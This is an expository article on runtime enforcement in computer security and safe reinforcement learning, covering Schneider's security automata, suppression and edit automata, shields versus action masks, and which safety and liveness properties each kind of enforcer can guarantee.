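# Shields and masks in runtime enforcement: suppressing or rewriting a system's outputs to keep it safe

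## What runtime enforcement is and what an enforcer can do

Runtime enforcement keeps a computer system within stated rules by changing what the system does while it runs. A component called the enforcer sits between the system and the outside world. It checks each action the system issues against a formal specification of what the system may do, and changes the outcome when the action would violate it. Much of ordinary computer security fits this description. Jay Ligatti, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, lists firewalls, spam filters, browser sandboxes and operating system file permissions as examples in his slides on the theory. Researchers have since applied the idea to hardware circuits, agents that learn by trial and error, and agents built on language models.

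An electronic door lock illustrates runtime enforcement. A controller, which may be a hand-written program or a trained neural network, receives signals from a badge reader and sends the bolt commands to unlock, lock or sound the buzzer. The enforcer sits on the wire between the controller and the bolt.

### Why correct a system while it runs

An alternative to runtime enforcement is to prove the controller correct before it is installed. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the rules. The number of states can make this impractical. A building with 30 doors, each locked or unlocked, has 2³⁰ configurations, a little over a billion, even before the model includes badges or timers, and each additional door doubles that number. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*,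 gives this "state explosion" as the reason for moving part of the checking to after deployment.

Size is only one obstacle. People commonly run software without having its source code, as Gheorghe and Crispo (2011) point out in *A Survey of Runtime Policy Enforcement Techniques and Implementations*. A trained network is hard to read even for its owner; Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the decision-making of learned systems as "often highly opaque". Sometimes the environment is not fully known in advance. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, in *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement*, give the example of mobile robots, whose exact working conditions often become known only at run time, so a proof about a model of the environment may not hold in the real one.

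A system that is still learning is harder to prove safe, because its behaviour is not yet fixed. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually settles on a way of acting. Along the way, it has to explore actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that penalties for unsafe actions do not guarantee that the agent will stop choosing them, even once it has finished exploring. An earlier survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), states that nobody can verify a learner's safety upfront, even if it happens to be safe, because its behaviour is unknown in advance and often random.

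Runtime verification monitors the one run that actually takes place and reports any violation, instead of proving the system correct before use. This is far less work than examining every possible run, but if the door opens to a stranger, the report comes after the stranger is inside. Cassar also describes runtime adaptation, in which the monitor responds to trouble by changing parts of the system, for example to keep the same error from recurring. Adaptation may still let the first violation happen. An enforcer has to act before the forbidden action takes effect, so every command must pass through it. Any delay in the enforcer therefore delays the door, and a mistake in the enforcer can leave the door open.

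Correcting a system during the run can have much the same effect as correcting it beforehand. Aceto and colleagues compared an enforcer that drops actions with controlled system synthesis, which removes bad behaviour from the system before deployment. They proved that, for rules of the form "something bad never happens" written in a restricted logic, the two resulting systems can produce exactly the same sequences of actions. The practical difference is that synthesis works through the system's state space in advance, whereas Aceto and colleagues derive their enforcer from the rule alone.

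### Traces, specifications, safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of actions, or of inputs and outputs, that a system produces as it runs. "Badge, unlock, open, close, lock" is a trace of the door. Traces can be infinite because a controller may run forever.

A specification is a formal statement of which traces are allowed, such as "every unlock comes directly after a valid badge". People usually write specifications as formulas in a logic or as automata, which are machines that move from state to state as they read the trace. Ideally the specification states only what must hold, and an algorithm derives the enforcer from it. Cassar complains that most approaches instead make the person writing the rule work out by hand where the enforcer should drop or add an action.

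Specifications of this kind apply to each trace separately, so they cannot express some sensible rules. One such rule is that the lock's behaviour must reveal nothing about who is inside. Checking it would require comparing the actual run with the runs that other occupants would have caused. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends on what happens in other possible runs, and an enforcer observes only one. In practice, enforcers handle such cases by imposing a stricter rule that implies the intended one.

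Two kinds of specification matter most among those that judge single traces. The exact definitions below follow *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005). P(σ) means "the trace σ is allowed".

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and every violation can be detected from a finite beginning of the trace. Formally, if P(σ) fails, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) fails for every trace τ that starts with σ′. "The door never unlocks without a valid badge" is a safety property because once the door has unlocked without one, no later event can undo the violation.

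A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite trace can violate it. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite trace σ has some continuation τ for which P(τ) holds. "After every unlock, the door eventually locks again" is a liveness property because the next command could still be "lock", however long the door has stood unlocked.

A deadline changes how a property is classified. "The door locks again within 30 seconds" can fail at a definite moment, so Schneider counts availability with a maximum waiting time as a safety property. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), classify a very similar rule, that a program must release a resource within ten steps, as a mixture of safety and liveness. They differ from Schneider because they count a trace as a violation if the system stops after eight steps with the resource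 still held, even though the program could have released it in the two remaining steps. The classification matters because an enforcer that can only halt a system, the kind Schneider studied, can enforce only safety properties. Mixtures are normal, since Alpern and Schneider had shown in the 1980s that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

### Soundness is cheap, transparency is not

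An enforcer is sound if its output always satisfies the specification. The bolt never receives an unlock command without a valid badge, whatever the controller issues. An enforcer is transparent if a trace that already satisfies the specification passes through unchanged or is changed only into an equivalent one. An employee with a valid badge gets in just as she would without the enforcer.

Ligatti and colleagues put the two requirements into one definition. For every trace σ that the system issues, the enforcer must produce an output trace τ such that

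- P(τ) holds, and
- if P(σ) holds, then σ ≅ τ.

The sign ≅ stands for whatever equivalence suits the system. The strictest choice is equality, but for the door, two "lock" commands in a row might count as the same as one.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If an enforcer cuts the wire to the bolt, no forbidden unlock can get through. Suppressing all output in this way satisfies almost every safety property, because if the empty trace violated a safety property, so would every continuation of it, and every trace is a continuation of the empty one. The only exception is the property that forbids everything, which Ligatti and colleagues identify as the single computable safety property that no sound enforcer can enforce. Suppressing all output is less reliable for liveness properties. It satisfies "after every unlock, the door eventually locks again", since the door never unlocks, but it violates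 "the door eventually opens".

Some enforcers let some output through but are still stricter than they need to be. Schneider observes that a mechanism enforcing a stronger policy also enforces every weaker policy it implies, but that the stronger policy may forbid runs nobody objected to. Bauer and colleagues call enforcement "conservative" when it guarantees only soundness. Conservative enforcement is useful when, for instance, no exact enforcer exists, but a claim that a system is "provably safe" may mean only that its enforcement is conservative.

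Transparency makes the problem hard because the enforcer receives the trace one action at a time. Suppose the specification allows an unlock only if a log entry follows it. When "unlock" arrives, the trace so far is not allowed, but the next action may make it valid. If the enforcer passes the command on and the controller then crashes, the output breaks the specification. Dropping the command alters a valid trace if the log entry does follow. The enforcer could instead hold the unlock back until the entry arrives, or pass it on and write the entry itself if the controller doesn't. Both options require the power to do more than block actions. Some authors add a timing condition that rules out holding the unlock back. Under what Ligatti and colleagues call "precise" enforcement, the enforcer must accept actions in lockstep with their production, so it cannot wait for the log entry.

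Transparency is also a limited guarantee, because it covers only traces that are correct from beginning to end. Aceto and colleagues give the example of a server that must not answer twice in a row. Their enforcer drops the second answer and every later action of the server, yet it satisfies both definitions. Applied to the door, the same design would leave the building shut permanently after one stray command. Many later designs therefore add a requirement of minimal interference, meaning that the enforcer should change outputs only when it must, and as little as possible. Bauer and colleagues had already proposed a similar way to compare enforcers. Of two enforcers that leave the same traces unchanged, they prefer the one with the smaller average edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the input into the output.

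### Six interventions

What an enforcer can achieve depends on what it may do to an action. The usual interventions, arranged roughly by the power they give over the output, are these:

1. Halt: when the controller issues an unlock without a valid badge, the enforcer shuts the controller down and the bolt stays where it is.
2. Suppress: the enforcer drops the bad unlock while the controller runs on, so that the next valid badge still opens the door.
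3. Insert: the enforcer sends a command that the controller never issued, such as "lock" at closing time.
4. Delay: the enforcer holds an unlock that arrives before the badge check has finished, and releases it once the check succeeds.
5. Overwrite: where the bolt expects a command at every tick of a clock, the enforcer replaces "unlock" with "lock" within the same tick.
6. Restrict the choice beforehand: while no valid badge is present, the enforcer takes "unlock" off the list of commands from which the controller chooses.

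The ranking is only approximate. A delay is a suppression followed by a later insertion, and an overwrite is a suppression and an insertion at once. Restriction limits the controller's options instead of changing its output, so it requires a controller that can accept a list of permitted commands.

The environment often determines which interventions an enforcer can use. Halting works reasonably well for a door, which stays shut when it receives no commands, though even that is dangerous in a fire. It doesn't work for a drone in flight. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that an enforcer cannot halt the environment, so it must decide immediately whether to allow an action or replace it with a safe one. Physical systems also take time to respond. If a door's bolt takes two seconds to close, an enforcer that waits until a violation is about to happen acts too late. It must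 instead keep the system inside the safe region, the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

### Two uses of the word "shield"

Enforcers have many names in the literature, including monitors, security automata and transducers. Most of these cause little confusion, but "shield" is used in more than one sense. In work on hardware, a shield is a component attached to a circuit's outputs that corrects them when they would break the specification. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the term and broadened it. In the 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues distinguish post-shielding, in which the shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, from pre-shielding, in which the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Pre-shielding is also called action masking.

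From here on, "shield" means only an enforcer that acts after the system and replaces an unsafe output with a safe one. A "mask" is an enforcer that acts before the system chooses and removes the unsafe options. By these definitions, many of the papers that call their method shielding describe masks. The distinction affects how an agent learns, because a shield can cause the agent to receive a reward for an action it did not choose, while a mask leaves the final decision to the agent.

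### Every relevant action must pass through the enforcer

All six interventions work only if every action the enforcer is meant to control passes through it. If a mechanical key also moves the bolt, the enforcer on the wire cannot guarantee anything about who gets in, even if its designers have proved it sound. In computer security this requirement is called complete mediation. It is the first of three that Anderson set for the reference monitor, an abstract guard over all access to a resource. Gheorghe and Crispo summarise the other two as requiring that outsiders be unable to tamper with the monitor and that it be small enough for people to verify.

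Whether an enforcer meets the condition depends on where it is placed. Gheorghe and Crispo use the example of a rule against writing to files. An engineer can enforce it on the calls that programs make to the operating system, inside an interpreter that executes the program, or by rewriting the program itself, and each option gives a different guarantee. In the door example, an enforcer on the wire intercepts every electronic command, whichever program sent it. An enforcer in the controller's software may have more information, such as the badge holder's name, but it misses commands that another program sends directly to the bolt.

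An enforcer can observe some events but not control them. It can register that somebody has pushed the door open, but it cannot suppress the push. Time is the standard example. An enforcer cannot stop the clock, as Bauer and colleagues remark, so terminating the controller does not help enforce a deadline. Uncontrollable events also affect the definition of transparency. If the fire alarm goes off while the enforcer is holding back an unlock, the alarm goes out immediately, ahead of the unlock, and the output order no longer matches the input order. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* therefore replaces transparency with a weaker requirement called compliance, under which controllable events keep their order among themselves and the enforcer outputs uncontrollable ones as soon as they arrive.

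## Halting a system or suppressing its actions

The simplest enforcer can respond to a forbidden action only by stopping the program. Schneider used what he called a security automaton to work out what such an enforcer can achieve. Later authors, including Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, call it a truncation automaton because it cuts the trace short. A milder enforcer drops the forbidden action and lets the program continue.

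### Schneider's automaton

A security automaton has a set of states, at least one initial state and a transition function, which gives the possible next states for each state and action. It runs alongside the program and reads each action just before the program performs it. If a transition exists for that action, the program goes ahead and the automaton moves to its new state. If none exists, the enforcer terminates the program. A trace is acceptable if the automaton can make a transition on every action in it, so the same automaton works for both finite and infinite traces.

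Schneider's first example policy forbids downloaded code from sending a message after it has read a file. The automaton needs two states. In the initial state, "nothing read", every action has a transition, and a file read leads to the second state, "file read". In that state, every action except "send" has a transition, which leads back to the same state. No transition leads back to "nothing read", so the ban on sending is permanent.

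Suppose a program tries to perform the actions "send", "read", "sort", "send", "save", "send". The first "send" passes because the program has not read anything yet. The "read" also passes and changes the automaton's state, and "sort" passes without changing it. The automaton has no transition for "send" in this state, so the enforcer terminates the program at the second "send". The output trace is "send", "read", "sort". The program never reaches "save", although saving would have been harmless.

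The automaton detects only what its designer has defined as a "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition must include them all. The program must also be unable to change the automaton's state, because resetting it to "nothing read" would let the program send again.

The overhead of enforcement depends on what counts as an action. If every change to the program's memory counts, the enforcer has to intervene at each machine instruction. If only calls to the operating system count, the enforcer can be built into the code that already handles those calls. Actions that would leave the automaton's state unchanged need not reach it. Schneider and Erlingsson also built prototypes that write the automaton into the program's own code, one for Intel x86 machine code and one for the Java virtual machine.

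Halting enforcers are easy to combine. If several automata monitor the same program and any one of them can terminate it, together they enforce all of their policies. Designers can therefore write many small policies instead of one large one.

### Why halting can enforce only safety properties

Schneider's argument starts from the fact that a halting enforcer has no information about the future. Suppose a finite trace σ′ violates the specification P, but some longer trace beginning with σ′ satisfies it. The enforcer cannot let σ′ through, because the program might stop right after it. So for any P that it can enforce, a violation must be permanent, meaning that if P(σ′) fails, P(σ′τ) must fail for every continuation τ.

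An enforcer that rejects a trace must also do so after a finite number of steps. If P fails for an infinite trace, it must therefore already fail for some finite prefix of that trace. A specification that meets both conditions is a safety property.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller and a customer. An automaton can require that the seller do nothing except deliver the service once the customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver. A seller who takes the money and then stops acting has performed no forbidden action, and halting the seller would not help the customer.

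Halting can enforce only safety properties, and it cannot enforce all of them. Memory is one theoretical obstacle, since a rule that some variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values would require the automaton to store a number that grows without bound. Schneider expects real policies to need little storage and considers lack of control over the program a more serious obstacle.

### Dropping the action and letting the program continue

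Bauer and colleagues defined the suppression automaton in 2002. It has states and transitions like Schneider's automaton, plus a function that marks each action in each state with + (emit) or − (suppress). For the file policy, the designer adds one transition to the "file read" state that suppresses "send" and keeps the automaton in that state. The table shows both enforcers on the same program.

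| Program's action | State before the action | Halting enforcer | Suppressing enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | nothing read | emits | emits |
| read | nothing read | emits | emits |
| sort | file read | emits | emits |
| send | file read | terminates the program | drops |
| save | file read | – | emits |
| send | file read | – | drops |
| **Output trace** | | **send, read, sort** | **send, read, sort, save** |

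Both outputs satisfy the policy, and both enforcers leave every valid trace unchanged. They differ only in how they treat a program that breaks the rule. The halting enforcer removed three actions from the trace, an edit distance of three, while the suppressing enforcer removed two. The gap could be much larger in a longer run, because halting discards every action after the first violation.

The extra freedom to suppress actions does not enlarge the set of enforceable specifications if the program could issue any sequence of actions. Bauer and colleagues proved that a suppression automaton that leaves valid traces unchanged can then enforce only safety properties. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, a preprint (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), shows why with a short proof. If a specification forbids the trace u but allows the longer trace uv, the enforcer must emit u in case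 v follows, yet withhold it in case the program stops there. The earlier example of an unlock that is valid only if a log entry follows has the same form. The proof applies to any enforcer that cannot hold actions for later release, whatever else it can do to them.

Suppression can enforce policies that halting can't when some sequences are impossible, for instance because somebody has analysed the program beforehand. Bauer and colleagues imagine an operator whose published rule lets programs use a resource at most twice. Every program acquires the resource, uses it zero, one or two times, and releases it. The operator then finds that the system can't handle the load and wants to allow only one use, still followed by a release. Halting a program at its second use would leave the resource unreleased, but a suppressing enforcer can drop that use and let the program continue to the release,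 since every possible trace ends with one.

Letting the program continue is also risky, because it may act as if a silently suppressed message had arrived. If the suppressed action was meant to fetch input, the program may be unable to continue properly. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the enforcer signal the program, perhaps by raising a security exception that the program can catch. Schneider had considered notifying the program instead of terminating it, but kept termination as the general case because some safety properties leave no acceptable next step. For example, if a program must release a resource within a fixed number of steps and has used them all, any further action except the release breaks the rule, and stopping the program prevents such an action.

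### Generating a suppressing enforcer from a formula

In the examples so far, a person designed the automaton. Aceto and colleagues wanted to derive a suppressing enforcer from the specification automatically and prove it correct. They left out insertion and replacement partly because an enforcer that creates an action must also supply the action's data, and there may be no sensible default.

They write specifications in µHML, short for Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion. A µHML formula describes the branching structure of everything a system could do, rather than one trace. The logic is expressive enough to contain widely used temporal logics such as LTL and CTL. Aceto and colleagues show that suppression can enforce a fragment of it called sHML, whose formulas use only these parts:

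- tt and ff, which stand for true and false;
- φ ∧ ψ, which requires both φ and ψ;
- [a]φ, which requires φ to hold after every a that the system can perform;
- max X.φ, which lets φ refer back to itself through the variable X, so that a requirement can repeat forever.

The formula [a]ff therefore forbids a, because if the system could perform it, "false" would have to hold afterwards. Aceto and colleagues use the example of a server that must not take a second request before it has answered the first:

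max X. [req]( [ans]X ∧ [req]ff )

After a request, an answer leads back to the beginning of the formula, and another request is a violation.

The procedure translates the formula piece by piece. A recursion becomes a loop in the enforcer. A part of the form [a]φ, where φ is not ff, becomes "let a through and continue with the enforcer for φ". A part of the form [a]ff becomes "drop a and stay here", so the enforcer drops a again if it recurs. For the server, the resulting enforcer lets the first request through and drops any further requests until the server answers. It lets the answer through and returns to the start. The same rules turn the file policy into the suppressing enforcer in the table above.

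Piecewise translation fails if two parts of a formula begin with the same action. The server rule can also take the form

max X. ( [req][ans]X ∧ [req][req]ff )

which has the same meaning. Translated directly, it gives an enforcer with two branches for the first request, only one of which drops the second request. If the enforcer follows the other branch, the violation gets through. Aceto and colleagues therefore first rewrite each formula into a normal form in which any action matches at most one branch. Their method adapts the standard construction that turns a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one, and they prove that every sHML formula has an equivalent in normal form.

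They then prove that the generated enforcers are sound, meaning that any system with the enforcer attached satisfies the formula, provided the formula can be satisfied. They also prove that the enforcers are transparent, in a stronger sense than equality of traces. If a system already satisfies the formula, it is bisimilar to the same system with the enforcer attached, which means that each can match the other action by action and always has the same choices open afterwards. For systems that violate the formula, they also show that any trace the system could produce without a violation remains possible under enforcement. For example, a server that sometimes takes two requests in a row can still take one request and answer it.

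These guarantees hold only for the formula as written. If the server performs an action the formula does not cover, such as writing a log entry, the enforcer allows that action and everything after it. This is correct, since the formula places no condition on what follows a log entry. But if the person who wrote the formula meant the rule to hold throughout and forgot to include logging, the enforcer will stop enforcing the rule at the first log entry.

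Some µHML formulas cannot be enforced by any suppressing enforcer. Aceto and colleagues give the example [req]ff ∨ [ans]ff, which requires that a system be unable to perform "req" or unable to perform "ans". A system that can perform both violates the formula, and a system that can only perform "req" satisfies it. When "req" arrives, the enforcer cannot tell which system it is attached to, because it cannot see whether the system could have performed "ans" instead. Dropping the action would damage the second system, and letting actions through would leave the first in violation.

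Aceto and colleagues left for future work the question of whether sHML contains everything suppression can enforce. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) extends the approach to a two-way setting and shows that enforcers that disable actions can enforce every formula in the normalised fragment. detectEr, a tool for checking concurrent programs written in Erlang and Elixir, uses the same fragment as its specification language.

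### Actions that an enforcer can observe but not stop

Halting and suppressing both assume that the enforcer can prevent the action that would break the rule. Basin, Jugé and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), dividing actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent by terminating the system, and ones it can only observe. Enforcers can only observe clock ticks, and many can only observe administrative changes. For example, an enforcer inside one application can see that somebody has given a user a new role, but cannot stop it.

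Two of their policies show the effect. The first prohibits logins for at least three time units after a failed login attempt. The enforcer can't prevent the failure or the clock ticks, only observe them, but it can enforce the policy by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed.

The second policy requires every request to lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first. Suppose a request arrives and three ticks pass without a delivery. The policy still allows this trace, so a transparent enforcer must allow it too. A fourth tick then violates the policy, and the enforcer cannot prevent that tick even by terminating the system. The enforcer could have blocked the request at the outset, but that would also have blocked requests that would have led to a delivery in time.

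Both policies are safety properties in the usual sense, so Basin and colleagues define a stricter notion. It requires every violating trace to have a finite beginning that cannot be repaired and does not end in an action the enforcer can only observe. In the login policy the irreparable step is a login, which the enforcer can prevent, but in the delivery policy it is a tick, which the enforcer can only observe. The stricter definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions for enforcement by termination, whereas Schneider's conditions were only necessary.

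Whether an algorithm can check in advance if a policy is enforceable depends on how the policy is written. Basin and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for policies that a finite automaton can describe, which means an algorithm can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory but may take a very long time. For context-free languages, a richer class that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, they prove that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

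Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, refine the division into four kinds of action: those an enforcer can drop but not create, such as sending an email; those it can create but not drop, such as an extra delay before a request; those it can both create and drop; and those it can only observe. They prove that giving an enforcer more control over any action never shrinks the set of specifications it can enforce. An enforcer that can only observe can enforce just one specification, the one that allows every trace. The file policy is enforceable only if the enforcer can drop every action that might violate it.

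### When outputting nothing counts as success

Whether suppression counts as transparent depends heavily on which equivalence the definition of transparency uses. Khoury and Hallé examine a permissive one. Because a suppressing enforcer can only delete actions, they treat its output as equivalent to the input whenever the output can be obtained from the input by deletion alone, which makes the empty trace equivalent to every input.

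An enforcer that can drop every action can trivially enforce any specification that allows the empty trace, by never emitting anything. This includes even many liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program eventually close every file it opens. Emitting nothing was already enough for soundness in most cases, and under this equivalence it is also enough for transparency.

Their main result for suppression concerns an enforcer that can drop some actions and only observe the rest. It can enforce a specification P exactly when P contains a stricter safety property P′ whose violations all start with an action that the enforcer can drop, and it does so by enforcing P′ instead. For example, the delivery policy of Basin and colleagues requires every request to lead to a delivery within three time units. "No requests at all" is stricter, and an enforcer that can drop requests can guarantee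 it. Under the permissive equivalence, the enforcer can therefore enforce the delivery policy by dropping every request.

Khoury and Hallé conclude that the usual definition of transparency is too weak for enforcers with this much freedom. They think a practical suppressing enforcer should remove from an invalid trace only the actions that violate the specification. The suppressing enforcer in the table meets that standard, since it drops two messages and keeps "save". An enforcer that dropped all six actions would also satisfy the usual definition.

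### When silence is unsafe

All the enforcers in this section depend on missing outputs being acceptable. They usually are when a program is sending messages, but not when the receiver needs an output at every step. For example, a motor that needs a new speed value at each clock tick may keep its last speed when no value arrives, and the specification may forbid that. A wire in a digital circuit always has a value, because the circuit reads whatever voltage is there as a 0 or a 1.

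Ngo, Massacci and colleagues study programs of this kind in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (2015). In their model, a program receives an input and must produce an output in finite time before it receives the next input. A program that has finished keeps producing a special end value forever. The enforcer cannot hold an output back until more information arrives, because the next input often depends on the last output. If the program proposes an output that would break the policy, the enforcer must immediately replace it with another.

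This is easy for the file policy, because any output other than "send" is allowed. Other policies can leave the enforcer with no permitted output. Ngo and colleagues give an example in which each output must be the next step in simplifying an expression of the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. If the starting expression can be fully simplified, the program eventually reaches the final form, and every possible output after that violates the policy. The enforcer would have had to reject the very first output, even though it broke no rule at the time. No algorithm can always recognise such a starting expression, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary computation ever ends. Ngo and colleagues therefore restrict their enforcers to policies for which an algorithm can check, after each output, whether a violation has become unavoidable.

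## Inserting, delaying and editing actions

If an enforcer can only halt or suppress, it can repair a bad trace only by removing actions from it. Many violations occur because something is missing, such as a payment or a log entry, and the enforcer must be able to add actions to repair them. An enforcer that can both drop and add actions can also delay them.

### The edit automaton

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, combined these powers in one machine. An edit automaton has a set of states, an initial state and three functions. Each function takes the current state q and the action a that the program wants to perform:

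- δ(a, q) gives the next state when the automaton consumes the action;
- ω(a, q) is + if the automaton emits the consumed action and − if it suppresses it;
- γ(a, q) gives a finite sequence of actions to insert, together with a new state.

An insertion does not consume a, so the automaton reads a again in the new state. At most one of δ and γ is defined for any action and state. If neither is defined, the automaton halts the program. Without γ, the machine is the suppression automaton described earlier. An insertion automaton has γ but cannot suppress actions, so it can only add actions or halt.

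The main example is a market in which a customer takes n apples with the action take(n) and pays for them with pay(n). In a simplified version of the rule, a valid trace contains only browsing and complete purchases, where a purchase is take(n) followed directly by pay(n). The enforcer in the table holds actions back until everything it has received so far forms a valid trace.

| Step | Input | Held after the step | Output at this step |
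|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | browse | – | browse |
| 2 | take(1) | take(1) | – |
| 3 | pay(1) | – | take(1), pay(1) |
| 4 | take(2) | take(2) | – |
| 5 | browse | take(2), browse | – |
| 6 | take(3) | take(2), browse, take(3) | – |
| 7 | pay(3) | take(2), browse, take(3), pay(3) | – |

The automaton records the held actions in its state, since it has no separate storage for them. At step 2 it suppresses take(1) and moves to a state that represents "one apple taken, not yet paid for". At step 3 it inserts take(1) and changes state, then reads pay(1) again and emits it. Since n can be any number, the automaton needs infinitely many states.

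The enforcer outputs nothing after step 3. Once the customer has browsed without paying for the two apples, no continuation can make the trace valid, so the enforcer also withholds the correct purchase at steps 6 and 7. The total output is the longest valid beginning of the input.

Neither suppression nor insertion alone can enforce the original market rule, which also lets customers pay before they take the apples. When take(n) arrives, a suppression automaton cannot emit the action, because the payment may never come. It also cannot drop the action, because the payment may come next and the automaton cannot restore what it dropped. An insertion automaton has the same problem when pay(n) arrives first. If it emits the payment, the customer may leave without apples. If it inserts take(n) itself, the customer's own take(n) may follow, making a valid purchase invalid.

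### Precise and effective enforcement

An edit automaton's advantage over a halting one depends on how strictly the enforcer must preserve valid traces. Precise enforcement is the lockstep condition mentioned earlier, in which the enforcer must emit each action of a valid trace before processing the next. Effective enforcement requires only soundness and transparency, so the complete output for a valid trace has to be equivalent to the complete input.

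Precise enforcement removes the whole advantage if programs can issue any sequence of actions. The enforcer faces the same conflict that limits suppression automata, since it would have to emit take(1) at once in case pay(1) follows, yet withhold it in case the program stops there. Ligatti and colleagues therefore find that truncation, suppression, insertion and edit automata can all precisely enforce exactly the safety properties.

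Effective enforcement removes the conflict because the enforcer may delay its output. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can then enforce every property in their framework, which covers only finite traces and requires that validity be decidable and that the empty trace be valid. Their proof uses the strategy in the table, in which the automaton suppresses every action until the trace so far is valid and then inserts the suppressed actions. A valid trace comes out unchanged, so the theorem holds even if "equivalent" means "identical".

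Suppression and insertion automata can enforce more policies under a looser equivalence between traces. In one example, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton can enforce this rule by dropping every unauthenticated login, since doing so turns a valid trace into an equivalent one. An insertion automaton cannot enforce it. In another example, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. An insertion automaton can add "show ticket to driver" before each boarding where no ticket has been shown, but a suppression automaton cannot enforce this rule. In practice, an enforcer may be unable to produce the action it needs to insert, for instance because the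 action requires a password or a secret key.

Insertion also lets a monitor precisely enforce more rules when some sequences are impossible. In the earlier system, every program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it. Suppose the rule now requires at least one use. An insertion automaton can let the acquisition through and, if the program has not used the resource, add a use just before the release. This works because no program stops between acquisition and release. Ligatti and colleagues prove that on restricted systems of this kind, insertion automata can precisely enforce everything that suppression automata can and more, and that edit automata can precisely enforce nothing beyond what insertion automata can.

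The right definition of enforcement depends on the application. Precise enforcement suits interactive programs, where an action must return a value before the program can continue, whereas effective enforcement suits database transactions, where a system commonly records the intended changes and applies them all at once or not at all.

### Infinite renewal properties

A web server or a door controller has no planned end, so a theorem about finite traces leaves open what buffering achieves for it. In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues answered this with a class they call infinite renewal properties. P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

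P(σ) holds exactly when P(σ′) holds for infinitely many finite beginnings σ′ of σ.

A valid infinite trace keeps reaching points where it could stop and still be valid. The market rule has this form because a customer who follows it and shops forever will repeatedly complete a purchase or browse.

The buffering enforcer works for such properties because it releases everything it holds whenever the trace so far becomes valid. On a valid infinite trace this happens infinitely often, so the enforcer eventually outputs every action and the output equals the input. An invalid infinite trace has only finitely many valid beginnings. The enforcer outputs the longest of them and then stops, so its output is valid too. The enforcer must be able to compute whether a finite trace is valid, and the empty trace must be allowed.

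All safety properties are infinite renewal properties, since every beginning of a valid trace is valid and an invalid infinite trace has only finitely many valid beginnings. Some liveness properties also qualify. One is "after every unlock, the door eventually locks again", because the trace so far is valid whenever every unlock has been followed by a lock. The requirement that a program eventually terminates does not qualify, because every infinite trace is invalid even though all its finite beginnings are valid. The buffering enforcer would pass on each action as it came and never detect the violation.

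The door example also shows that an enforceability theorem may guarantee little in practice. The buffering enforcer holds the unlock command until the lock command arrives, then sends both to the bolt at once. Its output satisfies the specification and equals the input, but the door is never unlocked long enough for anyone to get through.

### Store, release, halt: enforcers with finite memory

Edit automata encode the buffer in an infinite set of states, which makes them awkward to build. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier are associated with a more concrete design, the enforcement monitor. It reads the trace with an automaton and attaches an operation to each step. The basic operations are storing the current action in memory, releasing the stored actions together with the current one, and halting. In the market, take(1) triggers "store", a matching payment triggers "release", and an action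 that makes the trace irreparable triggers "halt".

Taleb, Hallé and Khoury report in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* that monitors with explicit store and release operations can enforce the response properties. These properties require some condition on the trace so far to hold infinitely often, which is closely related to the renewal condition. Taleb et al. also consider this model easier to implement than its predecessors, and note that it comes with an algorithm that produces the monitor from the specification.

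Real enforcers have finite memory, though, so they cannot enforce some specifications. Suppose the market lets a customer browse any number of times between taking apples and paying. The enforcer cannot release the apples before the payment, and strict equality also forbids it to output the browsing steps before the apples. It must therefore store the number of browsing steps, which has no upper limit and so cannot always fit in a finite memory. A finite enforcer suffices if the rule permits at most three browsing steps before payment. It also suffices if the equivalence relation allows browsing steps to be output before the apples, because the enforcer then has only the apples to store.

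*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) cites a result by Beauquier and colleagues about regular properties, the ones a finite automaton can recognise. Finite-state edit automata can enforce exactly those regular properties whose automaton has at least one accepting state in every loop. The browsing rule does not meet this condition because its loop runs through the state "apples taken but not paid for", where the trace is not yet valid.

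Taleb and colleagues mention a monitor by Fong that restricts memory even further by recording which events have occurred but not their order. This is enough to enforce the rule against sending messages after reading a file, because the monitor only needs to record whether the file has been read.

### When a program waits for the result of an action

More memory does not help an enforcer if the program stops issuing actions. A program that opens a file normally waits for the system to return the file before reading from it. If the enforcer holds back the open command until it sees the next action, the program and the enforcer wait for each other forever. The edit automata model does not represent the results that actions return, so even a program that reads a line of input and prints it back lies outside the model, as Ligatti and Reddy observe.

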